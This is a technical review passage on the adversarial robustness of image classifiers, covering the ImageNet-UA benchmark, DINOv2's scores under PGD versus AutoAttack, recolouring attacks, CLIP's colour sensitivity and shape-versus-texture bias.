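The core set has six more attacks. JPEG changes the numbers that the JPEG file format uses to store an image, and Pixel makes some blocks of the image coarser. Elastic warps the image, Snow adds flakes of varying brightness, Gabor covers parts of the image with patterned noise, and Kaleidoscope scatters coloured polygons over it.

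The benchmark's score, UA2 (Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy), is the mean accuracy over the eight attacks:

UA2(f) = (1/8) · Σ Acc(A, ε_A, f).

UA2 is the average of a model's worst-case accuracies under eight attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues define low, medium and high attack strengths, and "UA2" alone refers to medium. DINOv2 ViT-large averages 27.7%. An attacker who could choose the most harmful of the eight attacks for each photograph would leave the model with at most 14.2%, its accuracy under Snow.

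### Whether people still recognise the pictures

Kaufmann and colleagues showed the attacked images to paid raters, a check that many papers on large, visible changes leave out. The images came from 200 ImageNet classes. Raters chose a label from several options or marked the image as too corrupted, and the majority of four raters decided the answer. They were right on 95.4% of unaltered images and 91.2% of attacked ones. (The results for the eight attacks actually average 90.8%, so the published mean is slightly off.)

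Human raters classified 80.2% of Glitch images correctly, with 16.0% counted as corrupted or ambiguous, compared with at least 90% correct for every other attack. A model's failure on up to a fifth of Glitch images may therefore not be a real error. Human and model accuracy aren't directly comparable, because choosing from a short list is easier than choosing from 1,000 classes. However, the human results show that most attacked images still match their labels, so the models' low scores mostly reflect real errors.

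### What the search adds

With random settings, the eight attacks leave a plain ResNet-50 with 55.2% accuracy on average. After PGD has optimised the settings, it has 1.6%.

Optimisation has the clearest effect on Snow. On a sample of 1,000 photographs, ResNet-50's accuracy was 74.8% with random flakes, about the same as with no snow. Optimised flakes reduced it to 0.1%. On Kaleidoscope, random polygons reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 6.3%, so optimising them could lower it only slightly further. DINOv2 has its best result on Kaleidoscope, but some of its advantage there could come from tolerance of clutter rather than resistance to optimised attacks.

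An attack's strength also depends on the search method. Kaufmann and colleagues compared gradient search with a randomised grid search that had 1,000 tries per image. Accuracy was 74.1% under the grid search and 7.2% under the gradient search. They don't name the model, but it was presumably not the plain ResNet-50, whose accuracy is below 74.1% after a single random draw.

A thousand random tries did far more damage in Hosseini and Poovendran's experiment, which varied only hue and saturation. An attack like Snow has a separate setting for each flake. A random draw makes some flakes more harmful and others less so, and the effects largely cancel. The gradient gives the direction in which to change every setting at once to make the attack more harmful.

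Tests with random settings can also put models in the wrong order. Kaufmann and colleagues compared ResNet-50s trained in different ways:

| ResNet-50 training | Random settings | Optimised settings (UA2) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| L2 attacks, bound of 5 | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| L∞ attacks, bound of 8/255 | 40.6% | 10.0% |

AugMix and DeepAugment are forms of data augmentation, which means training on automatically altered copies of the images. An L2 bound limits the combined size of all the pixel changes instead of each one separately. The two networks trained on attacks rank last when the attack settings are random and first when they are optimised. A researcher who ran only the random test would choose DeepAugment, which is one of the most fragile networks in the table under optimised attacks. Most of the evidence in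 favour of web-scale pretraining comes from tests that don't optimise the attack, so it could mislead in the same way.

### How DINOv2 compares

The main results include the following models. Those marked L∞-trained learned from pixel attacks with a bound of 4/255.

| Model | Clean accuracy | UA2 | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 1.6% | 2% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 78.6% | 6.1% | 8% |
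| Swin-base | 85.3% | 15.2% | 18% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 86.3% | 17.7% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, with ImageNet-21K | 87.3% | 19.2% | 22% |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞-trained | 76.1% | 22.3% | 29% |
| ViT-base, L∞-trained | 76.8% | 25.8% | 34% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1% | 27.7% | 32% |

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested CLIP ViT-L/14, but they show its score only in charts. Any exact comparison therefore has to use DINOv2 to represent web-scale pretraining.

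(The published figures don't always agree with each other. A short table in the same paper gives DINOv2 27.7% under L∞ attack and 27.2% for UA2, apparently because of a slip between columns. The text also credits ConvNeXt-V2-huge with 19.1%. The figures above come from the fullest table, whose eight columns do average to the scores it reports.)

DINOv2 scores 27.7% and the plain ResNet-50 scores 1.6%, but pretraining is not the only difference between them. DINOv2 ViT-large has about twelve times as many parameters, a different architecture and a much newer training recipe. CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training photograph into another and blends their labels, raises ResNet-50's score to 6.1% without any extra images. The fairest comparison in the table is with ConvNeXt-V2-huge, which was trained on ImageNet-1K alone and has more parameters than DINOv2 and almost the same clean accuracy.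 It scores 17.7%, which reduces DINOv2's lead from 26 points to 10. Neither size nor clean accuracy explains this remaining gap, which is still substantial, but architecture might, since DINOv2 is a transformer and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network.

Swin-base is a less reliable baseline because it may have been pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Kaufmann and colleagues list it as an ImageNet-1K model, but its clean accuracy of 85.3% suggests otherwise. At the usual image size, its developers reported 83.5% for training on ImageNet-1K alone and 85.2% with ImageNet-21K pretraining. If so, its 15.2% result also reflects the larger pretraining dataset.

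The lead over the L∞-trained ViT-base is much smaller, and it depends on how one counts. DINOv2 is two points ahead in UA2, but ViT-base keeps a slightly larger share of its clean accuracy. The results by attack show how different the two models are:

| Attack | ConvNeXt-V2-huge | ViT-base, L∞-trained | DINOv2 ViT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0% | 52.6% | 14.3% |
| Elastic | 42.5% | 26.3% | 42.6% |
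| Wood | 21.2% | 47.2% | 39.7% |
| Glitch | 23.8% | 13.8% | 17.7% |
| Kaleidoscope | 24.3% | 8.1% | 46.2% |
| Pixel | 6.6% | 11.9% | 17.2% |
| Snow | 0.7% | 27.1% | 14.2% |
| Gabor | 22.2% | 19.5% | 29.9% |

DINOv2 beats ViT-base on five of the eight attacks, but its higher average depends on Kaleidoscope. Without that attack, ViT-base would average 28.3% and DINOv2 25.1%. Eight attacks are a small sample of what an adversary might try, and a different selection could easily have put ViT-base first.

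If DINOv2's UA2 score is sound, the comparison supports the claim that pretraining can make a model resistant to these attacks without lowering its accuracy on ordinary photographs. DINOv2 reached a UA2 similar to ViT-base's with 86.1% clean accuracy, whereas training ViT-base on attacks reduced its clean accuracy, as such training usually does.

### What the ConvNeXt pairs isolate

ConvNeXt exists in two versions at matching sizes, which allows a more controlled comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues give scores for three sizes, measured in millions of parameters:

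| Size | V1, clean | V1, UA2 | V2, clean | V2, UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 million | 82.1% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 9.8% |
| 89 million | 83.8% | 9.7% | 84.9% | 14.9% |
| 198 million | 84.3% | 10.6% | 85.8% | 19.1% |

V2 scores higher at every size, and its gains of 4.7 to 8.5 points are much larger than the gains in clean accuracy. V2 adds a self-supervised pretraining stage, in which the network learns to fill in hidden parts of photographs before it is trained on labels. It also adds a normalisation layer that rescales each feature channel according to how strong it is relative to the others. Each V2 model has both changes, so the gain could come from either or both.

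Even if all of it came from the pretraining, it would not be evidence about scale. The clean accuracies match the developers' published figures for both versions trained on ImageNet-1K alone. V2's pretraining used the same 1.28 million photographs as the later training with labels, so it added a second kind of training but no new images.

Combining this table with the main results gives a better clue about scale. ConvNeXt-V2-large (198 million parameters) has a UA2 of 19.1% when trained on ImageNet-1K alone and 19.2% with ImageNet-21K added, while its clean accuracy rises from 85.8% to 87.3%. More than ten times as many images therefore improved its classification but barely changed its resistance to these attacks. This is one pair of models, and ImageNet-21K is a curated, labelled collection about a tenth the size of DINOv2's. The 19.1% is also in some doubt, since the paper's text gives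 the same number for the huge model. Even so, this is the only comparison among the printed ImageNet scores that changes the amount of data while keeping the network the same, and it does not support the idea that more data helps. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on pixel attacks did score higher with a thousand times as many images, all computer-generated (about 51%, against 41.5% and 45.8%), but the bounds used in training also differed.

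Self-supervision without more data doesn't protect against pixel attacks either. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares a supervised ImageNet network with networks pretrained on the same dataset by seven self-supervised methods. Under one of the stronger PGD settings, the supervised network kept 0.28% accuracy, while the self-supervised ones kept between 0.14% and 1.20%. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, tied with SwAV for the lowest accuracy.

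### DINOv2 under a stronger attack

DINOv2's accuracy under pixel attacks is a reason to doubt its UA2 score. PGD with an L∞ bound of 4/255 reduced the plain ResNet-50, Swin-base and both ConvNeXt-V2 models in the main results to 0.0%, but DINOv2 kept 15.3% without any training to resist such attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues found this surprising and checked it with AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks.

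Researchers developed AutoAttack to get around gradient masking, in which a model looks robust only because its gradients misdirect the attack's search. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), many published defenses lost much of their apparent robustness when tested with AutoAttack. According to *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024), three of AutoAttack's four attacks use gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and so is unaffected by masking.

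Kaufmann and colleagues used two of the gradient attacks. Both are versions of APGD, which follows the same idea as PGD but adjusts its step size according to how well the search is going. APGD-CE raises the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to the correct class y. When p_y is extremely close to 1, the gradient of this loss can round to zero, and the search has no direction to follow. APGD-T avoids the problem by choosing a wrong class t and raising the ratio

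(z_t − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)),

where z_t and z_y are the scores of the two classes and z₍ₖ₎ is the kth largest score of all. Multiplying every score by ten makes a model far more confident but leaves this ratio unchanged.

| Attack | L∞ bound | ResNet-50, L∞-trained | DINOv2 ViT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 46.8% | 16.7% |
| PGD | 4/255 | 38.9% | 15.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 23.9% | 14.4% |
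| APGD-CE | 4/255 | 37.9% | 0.8% |
| APGD-CE and APGD-T | 4/255 | 33.8% | 0.0% |

The two APGD attacks together also reduced DINOv2's accuracy to 0.0% at both the smaller and larger bounds. The L∞-trained ResNet-50 was only a few points less accurate under these attacks than under PGD, so its robustness was largely genuine.

Quadrupling the bound in the PGD tests halved the ResNet-50's accuracy but lowered DINOv2's by barely two points. Even a resistant model loses accuracy as the allowed change grows, so DINOv2's nearly constant score already suggested that the search was failing on the same photographs at every size. On a 100-class version of the test, this failure reversed the ranking. At 8/255, DINOv2 scored 37.7% and the ResNet-50 15.7% under PGD, but they scored 0.0% and 13.6% under the two APGD attacks.

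Masking may not be the whole explanation. APGD-CE uses the same loss as PGD, and it removed nearly all of DINOv2's remaining accuracy on the full ImageNet test, so a poorly chosen step size could be partly responsible. Whatever the cause, the eight semantic scores in UA2 come from the same kind of fixed-step PGD, and Kaufmann and colleagues report no equally strong re-test of them. Each score is an upper limit on DINOv2's true accuracy under attack, and in the one test that was checked, the PGD score for this model was far too high.

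The size of the overestimate is unknown. DINOv2 scores 14.2% on Snow, 14.3% on JPEG, 17.2% on Pixel and 17.7% on Glitch, all within two and a half points of the 15.3% that turned out to be false. PGD may have failed on roughly the same 15% of photographs in each attack. Two untested assumptions give different corrected values of UA2. If only the JPEG score is an artefact, correcting it to zero lowers UA2 to 25.9%, level with the L∞-trained ViT-base. If 15.3 points of every score are an artefact, UA2 falls to about 12.7%, below Swin-base and both ConvNeXt-V2 models.

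DINOv2's scores on Elastic, Wood, Kaleidoscope and Gabor are harder to dismiss because they range from 29.9% to 46.2%, well above the level that masking produced under pixel attacks. DINOv2 may have some real resistance to warps and overlays, but a stronger search would have to confirm it. The ConvNeXt and Swin scores don't raise the same suspicion of masking, because PGD reduced those models to zero under pixel attacks.

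Similar overestimates have occurred with CLIP. In *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the original CLIP model averaged 17.38% accuracy across several datasets under ten steps of PGD with a bound of 1/255, and 1.74% under AutoAttack. Ten steps is a short search, which could explain the overestimate without masking. *Robust CLIP* (2024) used the same two APGD attacks as the DINOv2 re-test, with 100 iterations each, and found that they defeated undefended CLIP completely at both bounds tested.

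*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduces nearly every model without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, and it uses weaker attacks for its main comparison partly for that reason. DINOv2 had appeared to be an exception, but its score of zero in the re-test is in line with this result. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. The image classifiers in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) came close to the best published AutoAttack results while having almost no accuracy against attacks designed for them. Re-testing the semantic scores with APGD would therefore still give only upper limits on robustness, though probably much tighter ones.

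### Later tests of web-pretrained models

Later work has used some of the ImageNet-UA attacks, but not to answer the question about DINOv2. For instance, *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) uses Wood, Glitch and Kaleidoscope to study models that train on new attacks as they appear.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested a much broader set of pretrained models. The 36 models include versions of CLIP, SigLIP 2 and DINOv2, with training sets from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The alterations include random perturbations, coloured geometric masks laid over the picture, and the ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R images. The researchers call these black-box attacks, but did not use gradient search to adapt them to each model. They measured the attack success rate, which is the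 share of initially correct answers that an alteration overturns.

DINOv2 came first again. Its largest version had an average attack success rate of 10.3%, and the SigLIP models nearly matched it using about 155 times as much data. Across all 36 models, the trend with the number of training images N was

attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀ N.

Going from ImageNet-1K's 1.28 million images to DINOv2's 142 million should therefore lower the rate from about 36% to 30%. DINOv2's rate was 10.3%, so far below the trend that the number of images can explain only a small part of the difference. Most CLIP models did worse than the trend predicts for their data, which Zimmerli and colleagues tentatively attribute to the poor quality of web captions and images. Model size mattered more than data. A tenfold increase in model size lowered the rate by 13.4 points on average. Larger models also tend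 to have larger training sets (the correlation was 0.59), so the modest effect of data in the formula partly reflects model size.

Zimmerli and colleagues cite one of their baselines, Swin-L-384, as a model that does well despite training only on ImageNet-1K. But Swin's developers published results for that size only with ImageNet-21K pretraining, so the baseline probably had far more training data than Zimmerli and colleagues assume. Swin-base has the same problem in ImageNet-UA.

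These results are good evidence about average-case robustness, but they can't confirm DINOv2's UA2, since the ResNet-50 comparison showed that tests without a search can rank models in nearly the reverse order. Transfer experiments by Kaufmann and colleagues show how much such tests can miss. A small ConvNeXt-V2 was 67.7% accurate on images from the eight attacks when they were optimised against a ResNet-50, but 12.2% accurate when they were optimised against the ConvNeXt itself.

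Pretrained models are not uniformly stable even when no one searches for damaging edits. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured how far everyday edits such as JPEG compression and changes of brightness or contrast move a model's embeddings. They judged six large models from OpenAI and Meta to be generally non-robust, and found that the edits also lowered accuracy on tasks that use the embeddings. A moved embedding doesn't always change the model's answer, which may be why their verdict is harsher than the success rates reported by Zimmerli and colleagues would suggest.

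### Colour and texture within the benchmark

Glitch is the core attack that works most directly on colour. DINOv2 scores 17.7% on it, behind ConvNeXt-V2-large at 21.4% and ConvNeXt-V2-huge at 23.8%. Wood, which covers the object with a surface pattern, is the nearest to a texture attack. DINOv2 does well on it with 39.7%, but the two L∞-trained models with a bound of 4/255 do better, at 47.2% and 47.9%. DINOv2's highest scores are on polygons and warping, which have less to do with colour or texture.

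The benchmark's code also includes a true colour attack, HSV, and one named Texture. Both are among eleven extra attacks that don't count towards UA2, and Kaufmann and colleagues report no scores for either. Texture finds the edges in a photograph, draws them in black and whitens everything between them, with PGD setting how much to whiten each pixel. It removes a fox's fur pattern without replacing it, so it can't test whether a model would mistake a fox with knitted fur for a sweater.

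The HSV attack converts the picture to hue, saturation and brightness, then runs PGD on those values with a smoothing filter. Unlike Hosseini and Poovendran's attack, it can change different parts of the picture in different ways, but the changes are small. The medium bound is 0.03, which is about 11 degrees of the colour wheel if hue runs from 0 to 1, as it usually does. A change of that size could make a red fox slightly yellower or redder, but not blue.

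## Colour and texture: the cues that pretrained models use

A network that recognises foxes partly by their colour might survive a slight shift in hue and still fail on a blue fox. Pretraining on web images could change how much a model relies on such cues, because those images show objects in more colours and drawing styles than ImageNet does. If a pretrained model gives more weight to shape, an attacker who can change only colour or texture has less influence on its predictions. Researchers have tested parts of this argument, but few experiments include both an attack and an ImageNet-trained model for comparison.

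### One rule for every colour

ReColorAdv, the recolouring attack that Laidlaw and Feizi designed, sends every pixel's colour through the same function c. To give gradient descent something to adjust, it places a regular grid of points in colour space, where each colour is a point with three coordinates, and stores a new colour for each grid point. A pixel whose colour falls between grid points receives a weighted average of the new colours at the eight surrounding corners. The attack then looks for the grid values that minimise

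L_adv + λ · Σ ‖(c(g) − g) − (c(h) − h)‖,

where the sum runs over neighbouring grid points g and h. The first term falls as a wrong class gains on the correct one. The second penalises neighbouring colours that move in different directions. A separate bound limits how far any colour can move. When colours are stored as red, green and blue, the bound is about 25 steps on the scale of 0 to 255, roughly three times the 8/255 that Laidlaw and Feizi allow for separate pixel changes.

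ReColorAdv works best in CIELUV, a colour space in which equal distances correspond to roughly equal colour differences as people see them. The CIELUV grid has 16 × 32 × 32 points with three numbers each, or 49,152 numbers. The penalty encourages neighbouring points to change similarly, and a photograph uses only the grid points near its own colours, so the attacker has much less freedom than 49,152 independent numbers would give. The attacker still has far more freedom than with a hue and saturation shift, which has two numbers, so web data is less likely to cover the attacker's options.

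On CIFAR-10, ReColorAdv reduced a ResNet-32's accuracy from 92.2% to 3.0%. Training a network on greyscale pictures gave little protection, as its accuracy fell from 88.3% to 4.1%. Greyscale conversion keeps differences in lightness, which ReColorAdv can also change. A recolouring attack can therefore succeed on a network that receives no hue information, so its success rate is a poor measure of how much a model relies on hue.

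Laidlaw and Feizi also found that networks trained on ReColorAdv were 45.8% accurate under that attack, while networks trained on ordinary pixel attacks were 50.6% accurate under it. Resistance to small pixel changes carried over to recolouring surprisingly well, at least on this small dataset.

### Natural palettes and learned colours

Applying a single colour mapping to the whole image can turn the grass purple along with the fox. *ColorFool* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) avoids this by first dividing the image into regions with a segmentation network. It leaves people unchanged and keeps sky, water and vegetation within natural-looking colour ranges. Everything else, including a fox, can take any colour, on the reasoning that a wall or curtain looks plausible in most colours. The attack keeps each pixel's lightness and shifts each region's colour at random. It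 starts with small shifts and increases them with each try until the classifier makes a mistake, so it needs no gradients.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, take their palettes from real photographs. Their library holds 20 sets of colours for each of 150 kinds of object or surface. The attack picks a palette for every region, combines them in proportion to the regions' areas, and calculates a rule that gives the picture roughly the resulting mix of colours:

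x′ = T(x − μ) + μ_H.

Here x is a pixel's colour, μ is the picture's average colour, μ_H is the average of the target mix, and T is a 3-by-3 matrix. The choice of palettes depends on the regions, but the same T applies to every pixel. The attacker tries 50 palette combinations on a substitute network, keeps the most harmful, and adjusts T with 15 gradient steps. After ten rounds, the attack returns the best result.

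cAdv, the colour attack from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, discards the original colours and keeps only lightness. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs then repaints the picture, guided by small patches of colour called hints. The attack adjusts the hints and their positions until the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. To keep the result realistic, the 50 starting hints show true colours from areas where the colouring network is most certain, such as a grey road. This leaves most of the change to objects that could plausibly be many colours, such as an umbrella.

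Yuan and colleagues compared these attacks on 1,000 photographs. They used ResNet-18 to create the altered images, then showed the same images to other networks. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified:

| Attack, optimised on ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | ViT-S | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 11.4% | 13.3% | 5.8% |
| Random hue and saturation shifts | 93.4% | 46.9% | 44.5% | 22.2% |
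| ReColorAdv | 98.6% | 39.9% | 21.4% | 17.3% |
| cAdv | 100.0% | 40.8% | 34.4% | 30.4% |
| ColorFool | 93.0% | 27.8% | 35.5% | 9.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.9% | 72.1% | 53.0% | 32.8% |

Every attack fooled ResNet-18 on more than 90% of images. Natural Color Fool did slightly worse than the others on ResNet-18 but transferred best to other networks, probably because large, realistic colour changes depend less on the quirks of one network.

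The two transformers, ViT-S and DeiT-S, have essentially the same architecture and differ mainly in training, so comparing them gives a small clue about pretraining. Assuming that images misclassified before the attack stayed misclassified, Natural Color Fool caused errors on about 46% of the images ViT-S had classified correctly and 29% of those DeiT-S had. The most widely used ViT-S weights come from ImageNet-21K pretraining, whereas DeiT-S was trained on ImageNet-1K with heavy data augmentation. If Yuan and colleagues used those weights, the network trained on more data did worse, and DeiT-S's augmentation may be the reason. The attack was not optimised against either network, so this is evidence only about how well it transfers from other models.

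### What happens to CLIP when colours change

Three of these attacks are older than CLIP, and Yuan and colleagues list no web-pretrained encoder among their models. No published study appears to have run an optimised recolouring attack on both a CLIP-style classifier and a matched ImageNet-trained one, so it is unknown which would keep more of its accuracy.

The closest experiment with a real search concerns factory inspection. WinCLIP uses CLIP to find scratches, cracks and other defects without training on the product. It compares parts of a photograph with text descriptions and produces a map of each pixel's anomaly score. In *Investigating the Semantic Robustness of CLIP-based Zero-Shot Anomaly Segmentation*, Stangl, Arvinte and colleagues (2024) searched for the most harmful combination of rotation, hue shift and saturation shift for each photograph. They allowed any hue, a saturation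 change of up to 0.5 and a rotation of up to 90 degrees either way. Each search took at most 200 gradient steps and ran from five starting points. To keep the comparison fair, they rotated the anomaly map back before scoring it.

Their main measure, pixel-level AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen defective pixel has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen intact one. A random map would score about 50%. MVTec and VisA are collections of product photographs:

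| CLIP encoder | Dataset | Original | After search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16+ | MVTec | 80.1% | 59.8% |
| ViT-B/16+ | VisA | 76.4% | 40.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | MVTec | 59.1% | 26.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | VisA | 59.3% | 19.9% |

The drop of up to 20% in the abstract is in percentage points and matches only the first row. The same encoder lost 36 points on VisA. Three of the four final scores are below 50%, which means that in those cases intact areas of the altered photographs tended to get higher anomaly scores than the defects.

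These figures combine colour with rotation, so they don't show directly how much colour contributed. In an additional experiment, searches over hue and saturation alone caused larger drops than searches that also included rotation. The true worst case with rotation must be at least as bad as the one without it, because an attacker who can rotate the picture can also choose not to. Stangl and colleagues attribute the smaller drops to the rotation angle, which affects the score so unevenly that the search gets stuck. The table therefore underestimates the damage an attacker could do, and colour alone accounts for much of it.

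Even when every picture received the same hue shift, the score varied depending on the shift, by up to 15 points for pills and metal nuts in MVTec and up to 40 points for one kind of macaroni in VisA. Hue shifts had no effect on the photographs of screws, which were already grey.

This is a clear failure under a search over two colour settings, where broad training data should help most. However, CLIP has probably seen few close-up photographs of circuit boards in odd hues, and locating a crack depends more on fine detail than naming a fox does. Stangl and colleagues also report no comparison with an ImageNet-trained model. They did test a CLIP encoder with adversarial fine-tuning, which lost fewer points, but it started at only 37.7% on MVTec and 30.6% on VisA, so it had far fewer points to lose.

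They suggest another way captions might make CLIP sensitive to colour. Many training methods randomly change an image's colours so that the network learns to ignore them, but doing this to CLIP's images would make some captions false. DINOv2 is trained without captions and with random colour changes, but its result is weak on Glitch, the colour-shifting attack in ImageNet-UA. This doesn't support the expectation that DINOv2 would handle recolouring better than CLIP, although Glitch also cuts the picture into bars.

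### Yellow eggplants and recoloured scenes

Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, tested zero-shot CLIP on fruit and vegetables in unusual colours. They combined 37 class names with nine colours to make 333 search phrases, such as "purple lemon", then downloaded 20 web images per phrase and removed the irrelevant ones by hand. CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder scored 81.02% on an ordinary test set of the same classes and 51.25% on the new images. It often chose a class that matched the colour, such as lemon for a yellow eggplant.

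Gare and colleagues attribute the 30-point fall to colour alone, but their new set also contains sketches, drawings and artificial colourings, and the ordinary photographs came from a different collection that may be easier. However, CLIP's accuracy on unusual colours could be below 51%, because the 333 phrases pair every class with every colour, including its usual one, such as yellow for lemons. Recolouring the original test photographs would have separated these effects.

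Changing the class descriptions helped little. Gare and colleagues replaced the plain class names with visual attributes selected from images, which raised accuracy on the colour variants to 55.09%. Editing the attributes by hand, such as replacing "yellow" with "purple" for an oddly coloured lemon, gave small gains. Neither change closed the gap. This suggests that much of the problem is in the image embedding, which places a yellow eggplant too close to other yellow things.

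ImageNet-trained networks also associate colours with classes. When *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* let its colouring network use any colours, the successful attacks often used colours typical of the target class. Turning a grey road blue caused a classifier to label the image as a tench, a fish often photographed near water, though the car on the road was still obvious. The fruit test shows that CLIP still associates colours with classes after web-scale pretraining, but no ImageNet-trained model was tested the same way, so the test can't show whether pretraining weakened the association.

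Newer systems connect a pretrained image encoder to a language model to answer questions about pictures. *ColorBench* tested 32 of these vision-language models on 493 original images. It recoloured the whole picture, the part the question is about, or the largest unrelated part, shifting the hue by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Each image's question stayed the same, and its answer didn't depend on colour. A model got credit for an image only if it answered correctly on the original and all nine altered versions, so the score measures the worst case over a short, fixed list of changes.

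InternVL2.5-78B scored 86.2%, Gemini-2-flash 70.7% and GPT-4o 46.2%. These scores don't isolate the effect of colour, because a model that fails on the original also gets no credit. They are lower than ordinary accuracies would be. A model that answered each picture correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would score only 60%. GPT-4o's score is consistent with an average accuracy anywhere from 46% to about 95%.

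The scores are limited evidence about image encoders because they also depend on the prompt and the language model. Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score from 46.2% to 69.9% without any change to the encoder. The three LLaVA-OV models, which use the same type of encoder with language models of different sizes, scored 38.7%, 74.0% and 80.3%. The smallest model may have misunderstood many questions regardless of the colours. *ColorBench* finds that scores rise with encoder size (a rank correlation of 0.56), but the correlation with language model size is higher, at 0.71. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so their individual scores are out of date.

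### When shape and texture disagree

Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced the cue-conflict test in 2018 to find out which cue a network relies on. The test uses pictures in which the cues point to different classes. In their best-known example, a cat's outline is filled with an elephant's wrinkled grey skin. Most people call it a cat, but an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified it as an elephant.

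Over many such images,

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Geirhos and colleagues found a shape bias of about 96% for people and 22% for a ResNet-50. Training the same network on images with scrambled textures raised its shape bias to about 81%, so the preference for texture comes largely from the training data rather than the architecture. Very large models also have a higher shape bias. In 2023 Google researchers reported about 87% for ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion parameters pretrained on roughly four billion images.

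CLIP also leans more towards shape. Galindo and Faria cite later work by Geirhos and colleagues, which found CLIP closer to human behaviour in several ways, including a weaker preference for texture. Tu, Deng and Gedeon compared dozens of CLIP models with ImageNet classifiers and also found that the CLIP models tended to follow shape, though less so after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Pretraining on web data therefore seems to change which cue a model follows when shape and texture conflict.

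However, the formula leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. Suppose we test two models on 100 conflict images each. Model A gives 40 shape answers, 40 texture answers and 20 others, for a shape bias of 50%. Model B gives 30 shape answers, 10 texture answers and 60 others, for a shape bias of 75%. Model B has the higher shape bias but recognises fewer of the shapes. A high score can mean that a model is good at using shape, or merely that changing the texture causes errors that rarely match the texture's class.

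This difference matters for untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong answer. If a model labels the cat with elephant skin "teapot", the attack has succeeded, but the shape-bias score excludes the image.

### CLIP on repainted ImageNet photographs

Stylized ImageNet tests for failures caused by relying on texture. It uses style transfer to give each ImageNet photograph the brushwork and colours of an unrelated painting. The object's outline mostly remains, but its texture no longer indicates its class, so a model that relies on shape should still do well.

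In the RoZ benchmark, Wang and colleagues tested CLIP and standard models with the same four encoder designs:

| Encoder | Standard | Share of clean accuracy kept | CLIP, zero-shot | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 20.24% | 27% | 12.71% | 21% |
| ResNet-101 | 24.25% | 32% | 17.01% | 27% |
| ViT-B/32 | 30.58% | 39% | 17.19% | 27% |
| ViT-B/16 | 36.36% | 43% | 25.76% | 38% |

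CLIP was less accurate in every pair and kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy. The standard transformers may have been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but the ResNets very probably were not, and the result is the same for them. Increasing network capacity gave mixed results. A larger CLIP ResNet scored 21.32%, but a still larger one scored 20.52%, although it was four points more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

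CLIP does better when measured by effective robustness. If the curve has the same illustrative slope of 1 on the logit scale as before and passes through the standard model in each pair, a model with the clean accuracy of CLIP's ResNet-50 should score about 10.6%. CLIP's ResNet-50 scores 12.71%, two points higher. For ViT-B/32 the prediction is 17.1%, almost equal to CLIP's score, and for ViT-B/16 CLIP scores about eight points above the prediction. On ImageNet-R, the set of artworks and other renditions, the same calculation gave CLIP's ResNet-50 an advantage of about 40 points. Even by the measure most favourable to CLIP, its advantage on repainted photographs is small or absent in three of the four pairs.

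The contrast with ImageNet-R makes sense if CLIP's success depends on familiar styles. The web has many paintings and cartoons of dogs, made by people who emphasised the features that identify a dog. Stylized ImageNet repaints fur, background and small details without regard to what they represent, and few web images look like the result. Wang and colleagues also suspect that such synthetic images were missing from CLIP's training data. On this view, a greater shape bias reflects experience with many styles and gives limited protection against an unfamiliar style.

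The test has a weakness as a measure of shape use. Style transfer can blur the outline and remove the details that separate similar breeds of dog. The models must also choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, whereas the cue-conflict test uses 16 broad ones such as cat, car and bottle. A model could recognise overall shape well and still fail to tell a restyled Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier.

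### Does shape bias protect against a texture attack?

A simple linear model shows why one might expect it to. Let s and t measure how strongly the shape and texture of a picture favour the correct class over its nearest rival. Suppose the classifier answers correctly when

a·s + b·t > 0,

where a and b are the weights it gives to the two cues. An attacker who can reduce t by up to T succeeds if a·s + b·(t − T) falls below zero. With s = t = 1, a texture-biased model with a = 0.2 and b = 0.8 fails once T exceeds 1.25. A shape-biased model with the weights reversed withstands any T up to 5. If real classifiers worked like this, a higher shape bias would mean more resistance to texture attacks.

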